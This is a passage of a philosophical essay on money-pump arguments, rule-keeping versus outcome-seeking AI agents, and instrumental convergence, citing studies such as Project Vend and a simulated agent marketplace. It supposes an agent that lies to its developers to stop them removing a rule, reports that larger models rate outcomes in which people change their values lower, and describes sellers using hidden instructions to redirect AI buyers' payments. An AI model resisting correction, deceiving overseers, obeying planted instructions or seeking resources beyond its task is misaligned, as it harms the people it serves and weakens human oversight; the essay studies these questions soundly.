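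Huemer also asks whose actions count towards the limit. If everyone's actions count, a jury has to allow for the mistakes of all other juries, and the standard of proof rises with every trial. If only the jury's own actions count, one jury may need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt while another needs to be 99 per cent sure, because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. This is a practical problem for AI systems, because companies can run many copies of one. If each copy counts only its own sales, the buyer can get one record from each of ten copies. If the copies share a limit, each needs to know what the others have done, and a buyer can use up the limit for all of them.

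Another reply applies the risk limit to each person separately. Lee-Stronach discusses a version by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, in which a duty protects individuals and not groups. The ten records belong to ten patients, each of whom bears only a 1 per cent risk, so the system may sell them all. It could also sell ten thousand patients' records, although about a hundred of the patients would probably be identified. Huemer imagines a soldier with a 10 per cent limit per person, who can end a war by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. No inhabitant bears more than a 10 per cent risk, so the soldier may do this, but he may not end the war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent.

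Tarsney instead judges each choice separately, because he thinks rules of this sort don't concern combinations of choices. He accepts the odd result that someone who can kill both skiers with one bullet may do so only if they could also have shot each one separately. If a system that sells records judges each sale separately, the buyer can get around the rule by splitting the order.

### Giving the rule a large but finite weight

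Huemer's own solution is to stop giving rules absolute priority. If breaking a rule for certain counts as W against an action, a probability p of breaking it counts as p × W. An agent then gains nothing by splitting one risk into ten smaller ones, because the ten together count as much as the original. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can outweigh the rule.

The purchasing system can avoid this drawback because its score has an upper limit. It could get one point for finishing the task and up to a tenth of a point for the share of the budget it doesn't use, and lose 50 points for each violation. It would then maximise its expected total score.

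- If it is certain what each plan would lead to, it ranks them as before, except that it now also prefers one violation to two. Apart from violations, no plan can score above 1.1, so no plan that breaks a rule can beat one that keeps them all.
- Under uncertainty, it accepts small risks. Compared with doing nothing, it can gain at most one point, so it never takes on a total risk above 2 per cent.
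- If it can't finish its task without selling a record, it may sell one, at an expected cost of half a point. A second would bring the cost to a full point, which is the most it could gain even if the task used none of its budget. Ten would cost five points, whether the buyer asked for them together or separately.

This system meets all four conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, including continuity. A broker couldn't get it to break its rule by offering a billion dollars, because money beyond the budget has no value to it. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), which Lee-Stronach wrote with Seth Lazar, likewise argues that absolutists can answer the objection from risk with orthodox expected utility theory. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach adds that this answer needs a principled account of whether to judge single actions or sequences. The purchasing system judges whole plans,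 which raises Huemer's question about where one plan ends and the next begins.

That question matters because the benefits must stay bounded over the system's whole life. If the laboratory sets a new task every day and each is worth a point, a violation that lets the system do sixty more tasks gains sixty points, enough to make the violation worth committing.

### Rewriting a rule as an outcome

The points system treats "the number of times I broke a rule" as another feature of the outcome. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentialising. If any rule can be rewritten as a preference about outcomes, it may seem that the system was seeking outcomes all along, and that the distinction between following rules and seeking outcomes is only verbal.

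Whether it is verbal depends on the rewriting. Tarsney tests whether a rule is a genuine constraint by asking whether an agent would break it once to prevent several later violations. Suppose the rule forbids lying, and one lie now would prevent five later ones that are otherwise certain.

| The agent's aim | Lies once to save itself from telling five lies? | Lies once to stop five other people from lying? |
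|---|---|---|
| Not to tell this lie now | No | No |
| A life in which it never lies | Doesn't matter, as both lives contain a lie | No |
| As few lies of its own as possible | Yes | No |
| As few lies by anyone as possible | Yes | Yes |

Someone could describe all four agents as having preferences about outcomes, but they would still be four different agents. If the new description leaves every choice the same, it gives no new reason to fear the agent. Replacing "don't lie" with "minimise lying" does change the agent's choices, because it will now lie to prevent more lies.

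The purchasing system I began with matches the second row. Once it has broken one rule, every remaining plan contains a violation, so the rules no longer favor any plan over another. Someone who tricked it into a single breach could then persuade it to resell anything. Counting violations, as the points system does, fixes this but moves the agent to the third row.

An agent in the third row also has a reason to look after its own future. If its developers planned to remove its rule against lying, it would expect to tell more lies afterwards, which it ranks low. It might therefore try to stop them, and it would lie to them if one lie now prevented several later ones. Its concern about later lies keeps it from dropping the rule now to profit later, but also makes it harder to correct.

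An agent in the first row has no such motive. It cares only about the lie in front of it, so what it cares about changes from day to day. On Monday it refuses to tell one lie, and on Tuesday it tells five that it would rather have avoided. The proof above doesn't cover this agent because it assumed a fixed ranking of whole plans, and Gustafsson's pumps don't cover it because they assume fixed preferences.

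### Rules and preferences about the future

Another objection is that such agents, though possible, keep their rules only while those rules outweigh what they want from the future. On this view, arguments about consistency assume that an agent's goals concern the future, whether at one moment, at several, or added up over all time. The arguments fail only if the agent cares more about its immediate actions than about anything those actions could lead to. A large enough future would outweigh any rule with finite weight. For example, if the points system also gained a point for every life saved by the laboratory's research, it would break a contract to save 51 people.

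This is right about agents that give their rules a finite weight and value something without limit. It doesn't apply to the purchasing system, whose other aims can't be worth more than 1.1 points in total. So whether an agent keeps its rules depends on how much its other aims can be worth, and money-pump arguments don't raise that limit.

Another part of the objection is that even a rule-keeper will look like an outcome-seeker whenever its rules don't settle what to do. This is true of the purchasing system, which searches for the cheapest plan its rules permit. Suppose its contract forbids reselling hours, and the broker suggests that the system lend him the hours while he makes the laboratory a gift of $280. The system will agree if its rule covers only sales. As it gets better at finding cheap plans, it will find ones like this more often, so the wording of its rules will matter more.

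Developers also have a practical reason to give AI systems aims about outcomes, because people usually know what result they want better than they know how to get it. The laboratory, for example, uses a purchasing system because it doesn't know which supplier is cheapest. But people also care about how results are achieved. Many won't lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out, and they still pursue careers and raise children. Others may be more willing to cooperate with an agent that visibly keeps to its rules than with one known to pursue its goals by any means. That gives developers a reason to build rule-keeping agents, though it doesn't show that training would produce them.

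An agent can also follow a rule reluctantly or because it wants to. An office worker who has to get a signature for every purchase may resent the rule and look for ways round it. The same person may be kind to her partner because she wants to be, and wouldn't take a pill that removed that wish. An AI system might follow its rules in either way. As long as it keeps to them, it makes the same trades and avoids the same losses, so we can't tell which kind of system it is by trying to money-pump it.

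## Whether being exploited changes more than the exploited choices

Gustafsson's money pumps hold an agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last, so they can't show how losing its money affects the agent afterwards. It might correct only the choice that lost it the money, or the loss might start a wider change that eventually alters its goals.

The fruit agent could easily limit its losses by refusing to trade more than once with the same person, so that the trader gets only one cent from it. This is a local repair, a change that blocks one kind of exploitation and leaves the agent's other choices as they were. The agent's preferences are still circular, so three traders who offered one swap each could still collect a cent apiece. Nobody could run the cycle if the agent stopped preferring the quince to the apple, but that would change what it likes.

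### From weak goals to strong ones

The best-known argument that being exploited changes more than the exploited choices is Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She lists three ways the losses could affect a real system. The system may correct itself, the people or processes that produce it may correct it, or more consistent rivals may beat it.

Grace's argument starts from agents that already have weak goals, meaning some drive toward something, at least sometimes. An agent has strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which for Grace means maximising expected utility. She argues that weak goals tend to become strong ones.

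Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it trades ten blue balls for a red one or fifteen, and is just as indifferent when selling. A trader can then sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buy it back for ten. Grace expects such an agent to settle on an exchange rate of about twelve. She thinks it much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated such as a ride on a dolphin. She also expects it to become more forceful, because an agent that sometimes works for a thing and sometimes against it has less effect than one that is consistent. For example, a company wastes much of its effort if it goes through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the main business.

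If Grace is right, exploitation leaves an agent's aims roughly unchanged but makes the agent pursue them more effectively. That is bad news for anyone who hoped that confusion would keep a system with bad aims weak. But by the same reasoning, a system that keeps most of its promises and breaks a few when flattered would come to keep its promises more reliably. So Grace's claim isn't yet a reason to think that a promise-keeper will turn into an outcome-seeker.

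Grace thinks the changes favour ordinary goal-directed behaviour over odd alternatives such as constant twitching. Part of her reason is that AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about normal things such as money, points and clicks. Her prediction about their aims comes mostly from this claim about how people build AI systems.

Shah, who devised the twitching robot, agreed with much of this in the discussion under Grace's post. He accepted that the argument works if the agent already cares about something and the things it cares about are simple. He had objected only to inferring goals from intelligence, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be said to care about anything. He and Grace ended up with similar views. The force probably doesn't exist for agents with no goals, and nobody knows how strong it is for agents that have them.

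Grace acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Humans still make the choices in Allais's puzzle, even though the force could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years. She also isn't sure that a truly inconsistent creature should, by its own lights, want to reform, and only assumes that such creatures often do.

### Why a cheap fix can be enough

A commenter in the same thread, romeostevensit, pointed out that a creature might adopt a simple workaround for one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure to become consistent in general. Full consistency seems to take a lot of resources, so such workarounds are worthwhile.

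Suppose an agent loses $100 a year to one pump and $2 a year to all the others together. Making all its preferences consistent would cost $60, and blocking the one pump would cost $5. If full consistency were the only remedy, it would be worth buying, since it would save $102 a year. But once the agent has blocked the one pump, full consistency would save only another $2 a year and take 30 years to recover its cost.

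The hack loses its advantage if the exploiters are varied. Blocking twenty different pumps at $5 each would cost the agent $100, more than the thorough repair. So the pressure to change widely depends more on how many different ways an agent loses money than on how much it loses. Bales's point is about whether there are any exploiters at all, but their variety also matters, because a single persistent swindler mostly teaches an agent to avoid that swindler.

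Pressure to change can also come from the owner of a perfectly consistent agent. Suppose an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Grace concedes that the agent has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to alter the agent. Here a loss does change what the agent pursues, but the new aim comes from the owner. An owner who wanted more promise-keeping would push the agent in that direction instead.

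### People who lost money to an experimenter

Economists have tried out real pumps on people, mostly by means of an inconsistency called preference reversal. A typical experiment offers two gambles:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1;
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Given two gambles worth about $3.85 each on average, many people would rather play the safer one, yet set a higher selling price for the riskier one. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig explain how to exploit this in their 2016 review *How Bad Is Incoherence?* Their example is a woman with $2 who would rather have ticket A than ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5.

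| Step | Ticket she holds | Money she has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $2 |
| She buys B for the $5 she says it is worth | B | –$3 |
| She swaps B for A, which she prefers | A | –$3 |
| She sells A for the $3 she says it is worth | none | $0 |

When experimenters carry out trades like these, people learn fast. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) counted reversals before and after participants lost money in this way. According to Arkes and colleagues, reversals fell from 39 to 5 in a group limited to two rounds of trades, and from 55 to 1 after three rounds in a group with no limit. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

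These results fit local repair and full reform equally well, because the experimenters observed only the choices they had just punished. A 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien is a purer example of local repair, since people learned to lose less money without becoming more consistent. The trades cut the average cost of each reversal by 39 per cent, but people reversed their preferences as often as before, which was not very often.

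### Whether the lesson carries over

Telling the two apart requires looking at choices that no one has exploited. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) did this in *Rationality spillovers* by pairing a market-like setting, where reversals cost money, with a setting that had no such penalty. Arkes and colleagues report that a third of choices in the market-like setting were reversals at the start. The rate halved after three rounds and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth.

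The improvement then also appeared in the other setting, even when the choices there were hypothetical and when the gambles concerned the environment, so people were applying the lesson to things they could not sell. This is the best evidence from humans that being exploited changes more than the exploited choices.

The experiment shows that a fix can go beyond local repair and spread to other choices of the same sort, but it doesn't show that the fix reaches final aims. People stopped reversing by lowering the prices they had named for the gambles, which made those prices consistent with their choices. In the example above, the woman might cut her price for B from $5 to $2.50, after which the pump would not work. She would still like winning money, and she would presumably still care about whatever else she cared about before the experiment.

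People may learn the same lesson more slowly in ordinary markets. The abstract of a study co-written by the economist Millimet, reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009), describes field experiments with more than 800 people and concludes that market experience makes people's preferences more consistent. Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency, however. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) gave traders from the Chicago Board of Trade a version of Allais's puzzle, and some still made the choices that violate independence.

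Results without an exploiter are also more mixed. Arkes and colleagues describe experiments in which reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction, but also one in which six rounds with real money made no difference. In one study, market exposure eliminated the usual reversal, in which people overprice the risky gamble, but made the opposite reversal, in which they overprice the safe one, more common, so feedback changed people's choices without making them consistent.

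Laboratory money pumps are quick, repeat the same trade within minutes, and make the loss obvious. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets*, caution that this is unlike people's everyday experience of markets.

### What inconsistency costs outside the laboratory

If everyday inconsistency costs little, an agent may never have to learn a general lesson from it, even if it could. Echenique, Lee and Shum measure this cost in money for shoppers in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Suppose a woman buys six packs of coffee and four boxes of cereal when coffee costs $5 and cereal $4. The next month the prices have swapped, and she buys four packs of coffee and six boxes of cereal. Each month she spends $46, when the other month's basket would have cost her $44.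 She has therefore chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper.

An imaginary middleman could buy each basket at the prices of the month she didn't choose it and sell it to her in the month she did. He would make $2 on each basket, so her money-pump cost is $4 on spending of $92, or about 4 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues made this calculation for 494 American households, using two years of supermarket records from the early 1990s. Purchases were inconsistent in 396 of them. The typical cost was about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households did worse. Errors in the data could account for the whole amount, because the records gave shelf prices and left out many coupons. The middleman was also imaginary, so nobody collected the money.

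Consistency in these data may also reveal little about underlying preferences. When the researchers simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four in 494 broke the rule, so shoppers with no preferences would have looked more consistent than the real ones. The researchers also calculated that 26 periods of shopping contain about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. A fast method can tell whether a shopper has broken the rule somewhere, but calculating exactly how much money every cycle could extract is infeasible. An agent trying to remove every exploitable cycle from its spending would face the same difficulty, which is another reason to expect it to fix only those it notices.

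Arkes and colleagues looked more widely for harm from inconsistency. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, and none showed a person being continually exploited through circular choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversal, only four, the pump experiments above, tested whether reversals cost people money. The researchers then asked about 1,000 colleagues on a mailing list for cases where inconsistency had made people poorer, sicker or worse informed. They received ten suggestions and thought one deserved a closer look.

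They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or failed to publish when they found nothing. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality (2024)* argues that the amount an exploiter could extract is a useful measure of how far someone departs from maximising utility. That amount may still be a poor guide to actual losses if nobody exploits the inconsistency.

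Inconsistent choices sometimes lead to better outcomes. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of more than 800 people in which those whose choices violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those whose choices did not. They also describe a model of an animal that must find food in winter without being eaten. It chooses between three feeding places, A, B and C, which differ in how much food they offer and how dangerous they are. When its energy reserves are between 15 and 38 units out of 40, it has the best chance of surviving if its choices are circular, with B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C.

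The animal has a single, stable aim, to stay alive, and correcting its choices would harm it. So circular choices don't always mean that an agent's aims conflict. The essay *Accuracy and Coherence*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, makes a related point about beliefs. A thinker with limited time may have to accept some risk of inconsistency to be accurate, so removing that risk could make the thinker less accurate.

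### How competition protects a buyer without changing her

Exploitation may also be rare because exploiters compete with each other. Suppose a student has $300 to live on this week, $200 next week and $100 the week after. She always gives future weeks half the weight of the present one, and the more she has to spend in a week, the less an extra dollar matters to her. (Formally, her utility is the logarithm of this week's spending plus half the logarithm of each later week's.) Today she gives next week and the week after equal weight, so she would like to spend the same amount in each. Once next week arrives, she will want to spend more in that week than in the one after, but she doesn't foresee this.

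If there is only one lender, he can offer her $291 now and about $146 in each of the two later weeks. She currently values this the same as what she has, so a few extra cents will persuade her to accept. A week later he offers her $184 and $92 in exchange for the two payments of $146, and she accepts again. If lenders compete, none of them can keep a margin.

| | This week | Next week | Week after | Total |
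|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |
| One lender, after both trades | $291 | $184 | $92 | $567 |
| Competing lenders, after the first trade | $300 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Competing lenders, after both trades | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |

The single lender leaves her with less in every week. With competing lenders, she ends up back where she began without losing anything. More generally, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if her preferences over time are inconsistent and her beliefs about her own future behaviour are wrong.

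Because competition has removed the penalty, a buyer can stay inconsistent forever without even a local repair to her preferences. The protection is weaker if trading has a cost. In the 2004 version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson found that buyers can then lose money if they misjudge their own future behaviour. With a fee of $1 a trade, the student would pay $2 to go in her circle. A buyer who foresaw the second trade would not make the first, so she can avoid the loss by learning to predict her own behaviour, which is a narrower change than learning to want the same thing every week.

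### Whether language models are becoming more consistent

An AI system differs from a shopper because its developers can change it for every customer at once. Whether they need to change it depends partly on how consistent it already is.

Chen, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, gave a language model budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people and food, and applied the same kind of consistency test that Echenique and colleagues used on shoppers. The model scored higher than human participants, but its scores fell when the researchers changed the wording of the choices. This suggests that someone who controls the wording of offers may be able to control the rate at which the model trades one good for another, a kind of exploitation that supermarket shoppers rarely face.

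Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked models which of two briefly described states of the world they preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers. More capable models gave more decisive answers, had fewer cycles in their preferences, and valued gambles closer to their expected utility. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples examined formed cycles. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings than smaller models to outcomes in which people changed the models' values, so an owner who waited for an exploiter to reveal a flaw might find the flaw harder to correct.

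This looks like consistency spreading beyond exploited choices, since nobody had pumped these models over most of the outcomes in question. But for the same reason, the result doesn't show what pumping does. Training on huge amounts of human text, followed by training to answer in a consistent character, could produce the whole effect. The result also doesn't show how the models would act. A model has nothing at stake when it states a preference between two sentences about the world, and it could rank such sentences consistently while acting on quite different considerations when it runs a shop.

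The method also makes a model choose between two outcomes even when it has a preferential gap between them, like the woman who can't compare an orange with an apple. Averaging over its answers can then make the gap look like a mild preference or indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values language models express change with the format of the questions, and showed in a case study how a narrow choice of experiments can give an incomplete picture. This criticism probably weakens the finding of fewer cycles less than it weakens any particular exchange rate the models appear to have, because a trend across many models is less sensitive to the wording of one question.

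### A shop that gave things away

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, 2025, *Project Vend*). They told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack.

The customers, mostly Anthropic staff, soon learned they could talk it into things. It handed out discount codes, let people use them after the fact, and gave some items away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up a profit when someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

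The discounts are the clearest example of how little an agent may learn from a loss. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff. The model agreed this was a good point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could state the right exchange rate between goodwill and money when it was thinking about its finances, but it used a different one when a customer asked for a discount.

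These were not money pumps in the strict sense, because the customers used persuasion and it is unclear whether the model preferred the money to the goodwill. Its owner certainly preferred the money, so the pressure to change came from someone else's preferences, as Grace describes.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic's account of the next stage, describes several changes. Newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI system acted as chief executive and set targets. Loss-making weeks became rare. Because the changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them, but Anthropic thought one of the most effective was making the shopkeeper follow procedures. It now had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, whereas before it had quoted low prices and optimistic dates without checking.

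That fix added a procedure without changing the goal. The shopkeeper had been told to make a profit from the start, but it lacked a habit that connected this goal to its replies.

The artificial chief executive shows the weakness of local repair. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. The models had shifted from one kind of generosity to another because whatever made them generous was still there. Anthropic traced their generosity to their training as helpful assistants.

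After the first stage, Anthropic had also suggested training a model by rewarding sound business decisions. This is a much broader intervention than a checklist. It would act on the source of the generosity, and could well change how the model behaves towards people who aren't customers. But it would no longer be an example of exploitation teaching an agent thrift, because the reward would teach the model to seek profit and the losses would only be the reason for choosing that reward.

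### Buyers in a simulated market

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where AI buyers looked for a restaurant or a building contractor on behalf of customers, and compared how well each customer did. The AI sellers were built to win sales, unlike the shop's customers, who wanted snacks.

Buyers tended to accept the first reasonable offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Some sellers also tried manipulation, from false claims of authority to hidden instructions about whom to pay. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent every payment to the manipulative seller when it used hidden instructions.

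The sellers took money, as the first premise predicts, but the customers also lost a better meal or a better kitchen. The buyers' tendency to accept first offers is a fault in how they searched, and an instruction to collect three quotes might correct much of it without changing what they value. The simulation didn't test that, because it compared models as their developers had released them and gave none of them a chance to learn from a bad purchase. The differences between models show that resistance to manipulation is possible, but not whether a developer achieved it by training against one trick at a time or by making a broader change.

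The pump experiments suggest that agents quickly fix the choices an exploiter punished, and *Rationality spillovers* suggests that some of the change spreads to neighbouring choices. The shop suggests that repairs are local and don't fully hold. Language models' growing consistency looks like spread, but exploitation may have played no part in it.

None of these studies measured an agent's final aims before and after it lost money. A direct test could use an agent like the laboratory's purchasing system, which has a rule about keeping contracts. The experimenters would exploit one copy's inconsistent prices for GPU-hours, then retrain it on its losses until it could no longer be exploited this way. A second copy would get the same amount of training on harmless tasks. Both would then face temptations unrelated to computing, such as a chance to save money by breaking a promise to a client,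 or to gain influence that their task doesn't need. If the exploited copy broke more promises or sought more influence than the other, its losses would have taught it more than to avoid wasting money.

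## From saving resources to acquiring them

Even if losing money doesn't change an agent's final aims, an agent that wastes nothing might still be dangerous, because it may find that the easiest way to use fewer resources is to get more of them. The fourth premise denies this danger for agents whose final aims are action-based or bounded.

Suppose an agent has $100 and its only aim is to get a report translated by Friday, which costs $40. It could first earn $500 by sorting another firm's invoices. It prefers any plan that gets the report translated to any plan that doesn't, and between two plans that succeed, it prefers the one that uses less money. Whether it has a reason to take the side job depends on what it counts as using money.

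| What the agent counts | Task only | Side job, then task | Reason to take the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross spending: everything it pays out | $40 | $40 | No |
| Net spending: what it pays out minus what it takes in | $40 | –$460 | Yes |
| Net spending, but never less than zero | $40 | $0 | Yes, for the first $40 |

An agent that counts net spending never earns enough to stop, even though its task is a single report. After earning the $500, it would have the same reason to earn $5,000, and it might do so in more harmful ways than sorting invoices. The last row describes the laboratory's purchasing system, which would earn back the $40 and then stop.

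Money-pump arguments give no reason to prefer one of these measures over another. An agent that turns the job down ends with $60 and a translated report, the same as if nobody had offered it the job. It has lost nothing by Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, though it has missed a gain. Someone who counts missed gains as waste will say it wasted $500. The same choice arises with time. If the task takes two hours of an eight-hour day, an owner who counts idle hours as waste has given the agent a reason to look for other work.

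Avoiding waste gives an agent a reason to acquire resources only if someone has defined waste as net spending, which income reduces. A company can easily do this by accident, for example by judging its agent on the balance at the end of the month.

### When another dollar is worth having

If the agent cares only about the report and not about using less money, it needs only the $40 that the report costs. If it has $100, the shadow price of a dollar is zero, because an extra dollar adds nothing. If it has only $30, it has a reason to acquire another $10. A bounded aim therefore removes the reason to acquire resources only once the agent has enough.

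Now suppose the aim is to translate as many reports as possible. With $100 the agent can pay for two, and with $600 it can pay for fifteen. However much it has, another $40 pays for another translation. Similarly, an extra GPU-hour would still be worth 0.25 pages to the laboratory's system that divides its hours between pages and bugs, even if it already had 10,000.

A positive shadow price means that more resources would help the agent, but getting them may still not be worthwhile. If the side job takes up the afternoon the agent would have spent finding a translator, the agent has to compare how much the $500 would advance its aims with how much losing the afternoon would set them back.

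Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn this into a theorem. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds up the values. Its actions in a region can use up resources or produce them. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and produces more, as solar panels eventually do with energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether the agent will take resources from a region when it doesn't care what happens there.

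- If the extra resources allow a strictly better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan takes them.
- If they don't, but a cheap lunch is available that doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan, taking them is one of its best plans. Leaving them alone may be another.

A mild preference for leaving the region alone doesn't protect it either. If the gain from using its resources elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose by disturbing the region, every best plan still takes them.

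The strict condition separates aims that give an agent a reason to want the $500 from aims that don't. In each case, the agent starts with $100.

| Aim | Does another $500 allow a strictly better result? |
|---|---|
| One report that costs $40 | No |
| One report that costs $140 | Yes, but only $40 of it |
| As many reports as possible | Yes |
| Not telling the client a lie today | No |
| Keeping a promise to pay someone $150 on Friday | Yes, but only $50 of it |
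| As few lies in the world as possible | Yes, if money can prevent lies |

So whether an aim is bounded or action-based doesn't settle whether an agent needs more resources. A promise to pay $150 is clearly an action-based aim, and an agent with $100 needs more money to keep it. But the bounded and action-based aims in the table need a fixed amount, while the others have no limit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example of an agent with an open-ended aim. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0. It therefore changes a region whatever its values, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares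 suggest thinking of one region as the place where people live. An agent that wanted only three 1s and already had them would gain nothing by burning more digits.

That case is only partly reassuring, because the agent has no reason to leave the other digits alone. Similarly, an agent that counts gross spending and doesn't mind effort has no preference between taking the side job and refusing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see the same problem in the proposal, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, that agents should accept any plan that is good enough, because building a second, powerful agent that maximises without limit would also be good enough.

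### Buying a little more certainty

A stronger objection to relying on bounded aims is that no real task is certain to succeed. Suppose the translation has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, and each $20 check by another translator catches nine out of ten remaining errors. The agent can spend its remaining $60 on three checks, which cut the chance of an error to 1 in 100,000. With another $500 it could pay for 25 more. If it puts the chance of success above everything else, it has a reason to take the side job and then to look for another. The shadow price of money therefore never falls to zero, so the aim that failed the strict condition now meets it.

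But after three checks, the side job can raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that sorting invoices will make the agent miss its Friday deadline, the job makes success less likely. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

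A very capable agent might find ways to earn money with almost no risk to its task, for instance by having a copy of itself sort the invoices. If it cares only about getting the report right, even a tiny gain in certainty would then be reason enough to earn the money. But if it gives a correct report a finite value, say $200, removing the whole 1 per cent chance of an error is worth $2 to it, so it won't pay $20 for even the first check. It also won't take the side job for the sake of certainty if it counts the effort as a loss of more than $2.

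An agent that avoids waste and counts its time as a cost has a reason not to spend that time acquiring things it hardly needs. Some people expect the costs of acquiring resources to be much lower for a superintelligent agent. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this expectation already assumes something about the agent's desires.

### Whether power is useful for most aims

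Philosophers have asked a more general version of this question, about an agent whose aims nobody knows. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final aims make the same means worth pursuing, such as resources, power and survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would be useful for a wide range of aims.
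2. A wide range of agents would pursue it.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the $500 might be useful to the agent with the report, but it doesn't follow that the agent would take the job, let alone steal the money.

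Gallow tests the step from the first claim to the second. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires have been drawn at random, and asks which choices they are likely to favour. In a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to favour either one, whatever they are. Sia might want what the $500 would buy, but she might equally dislike sorting invoices. Gallow allows for such dislikes because real decisions involve how a result comes about as well as the result itself.

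He does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose options that lead to more choices later. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will let the first one go four times out of five. The side job leaves the agent with $560 after the task instead of $60, which gives it more choices, so this tendency favours taking the job if everything else is equal.

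Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to seek power or survival. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round she survives. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so random desires make her more likely to play. He also points out that Sia can be biased towards an option and still be unlikely to choose it. In one of his examples, she chooses the favoured one of three options only 38 per cent of the time.

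A critic objected that one-off choices are irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow answered that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of choices.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with randomly generated aims. If one situation offers everything another does and something more, this agent is more likely than not to choose it, and almost certain to if it extends the other situation in every direction. Money might extend an agent's options in this way, because it can make the agent better at pursuing whatever it wants.

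A gift of $500 would add options without removing any, because the agent could ignore the money and do what it would have done anyway. Tarsney's result would therefore apply. But a job that takes an afternoon removes some options and adds others, as Tarsney acknowledges most real choices do.

He also proves that no ranking of all situations by power predicts what an agent with unknown aims will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

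| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
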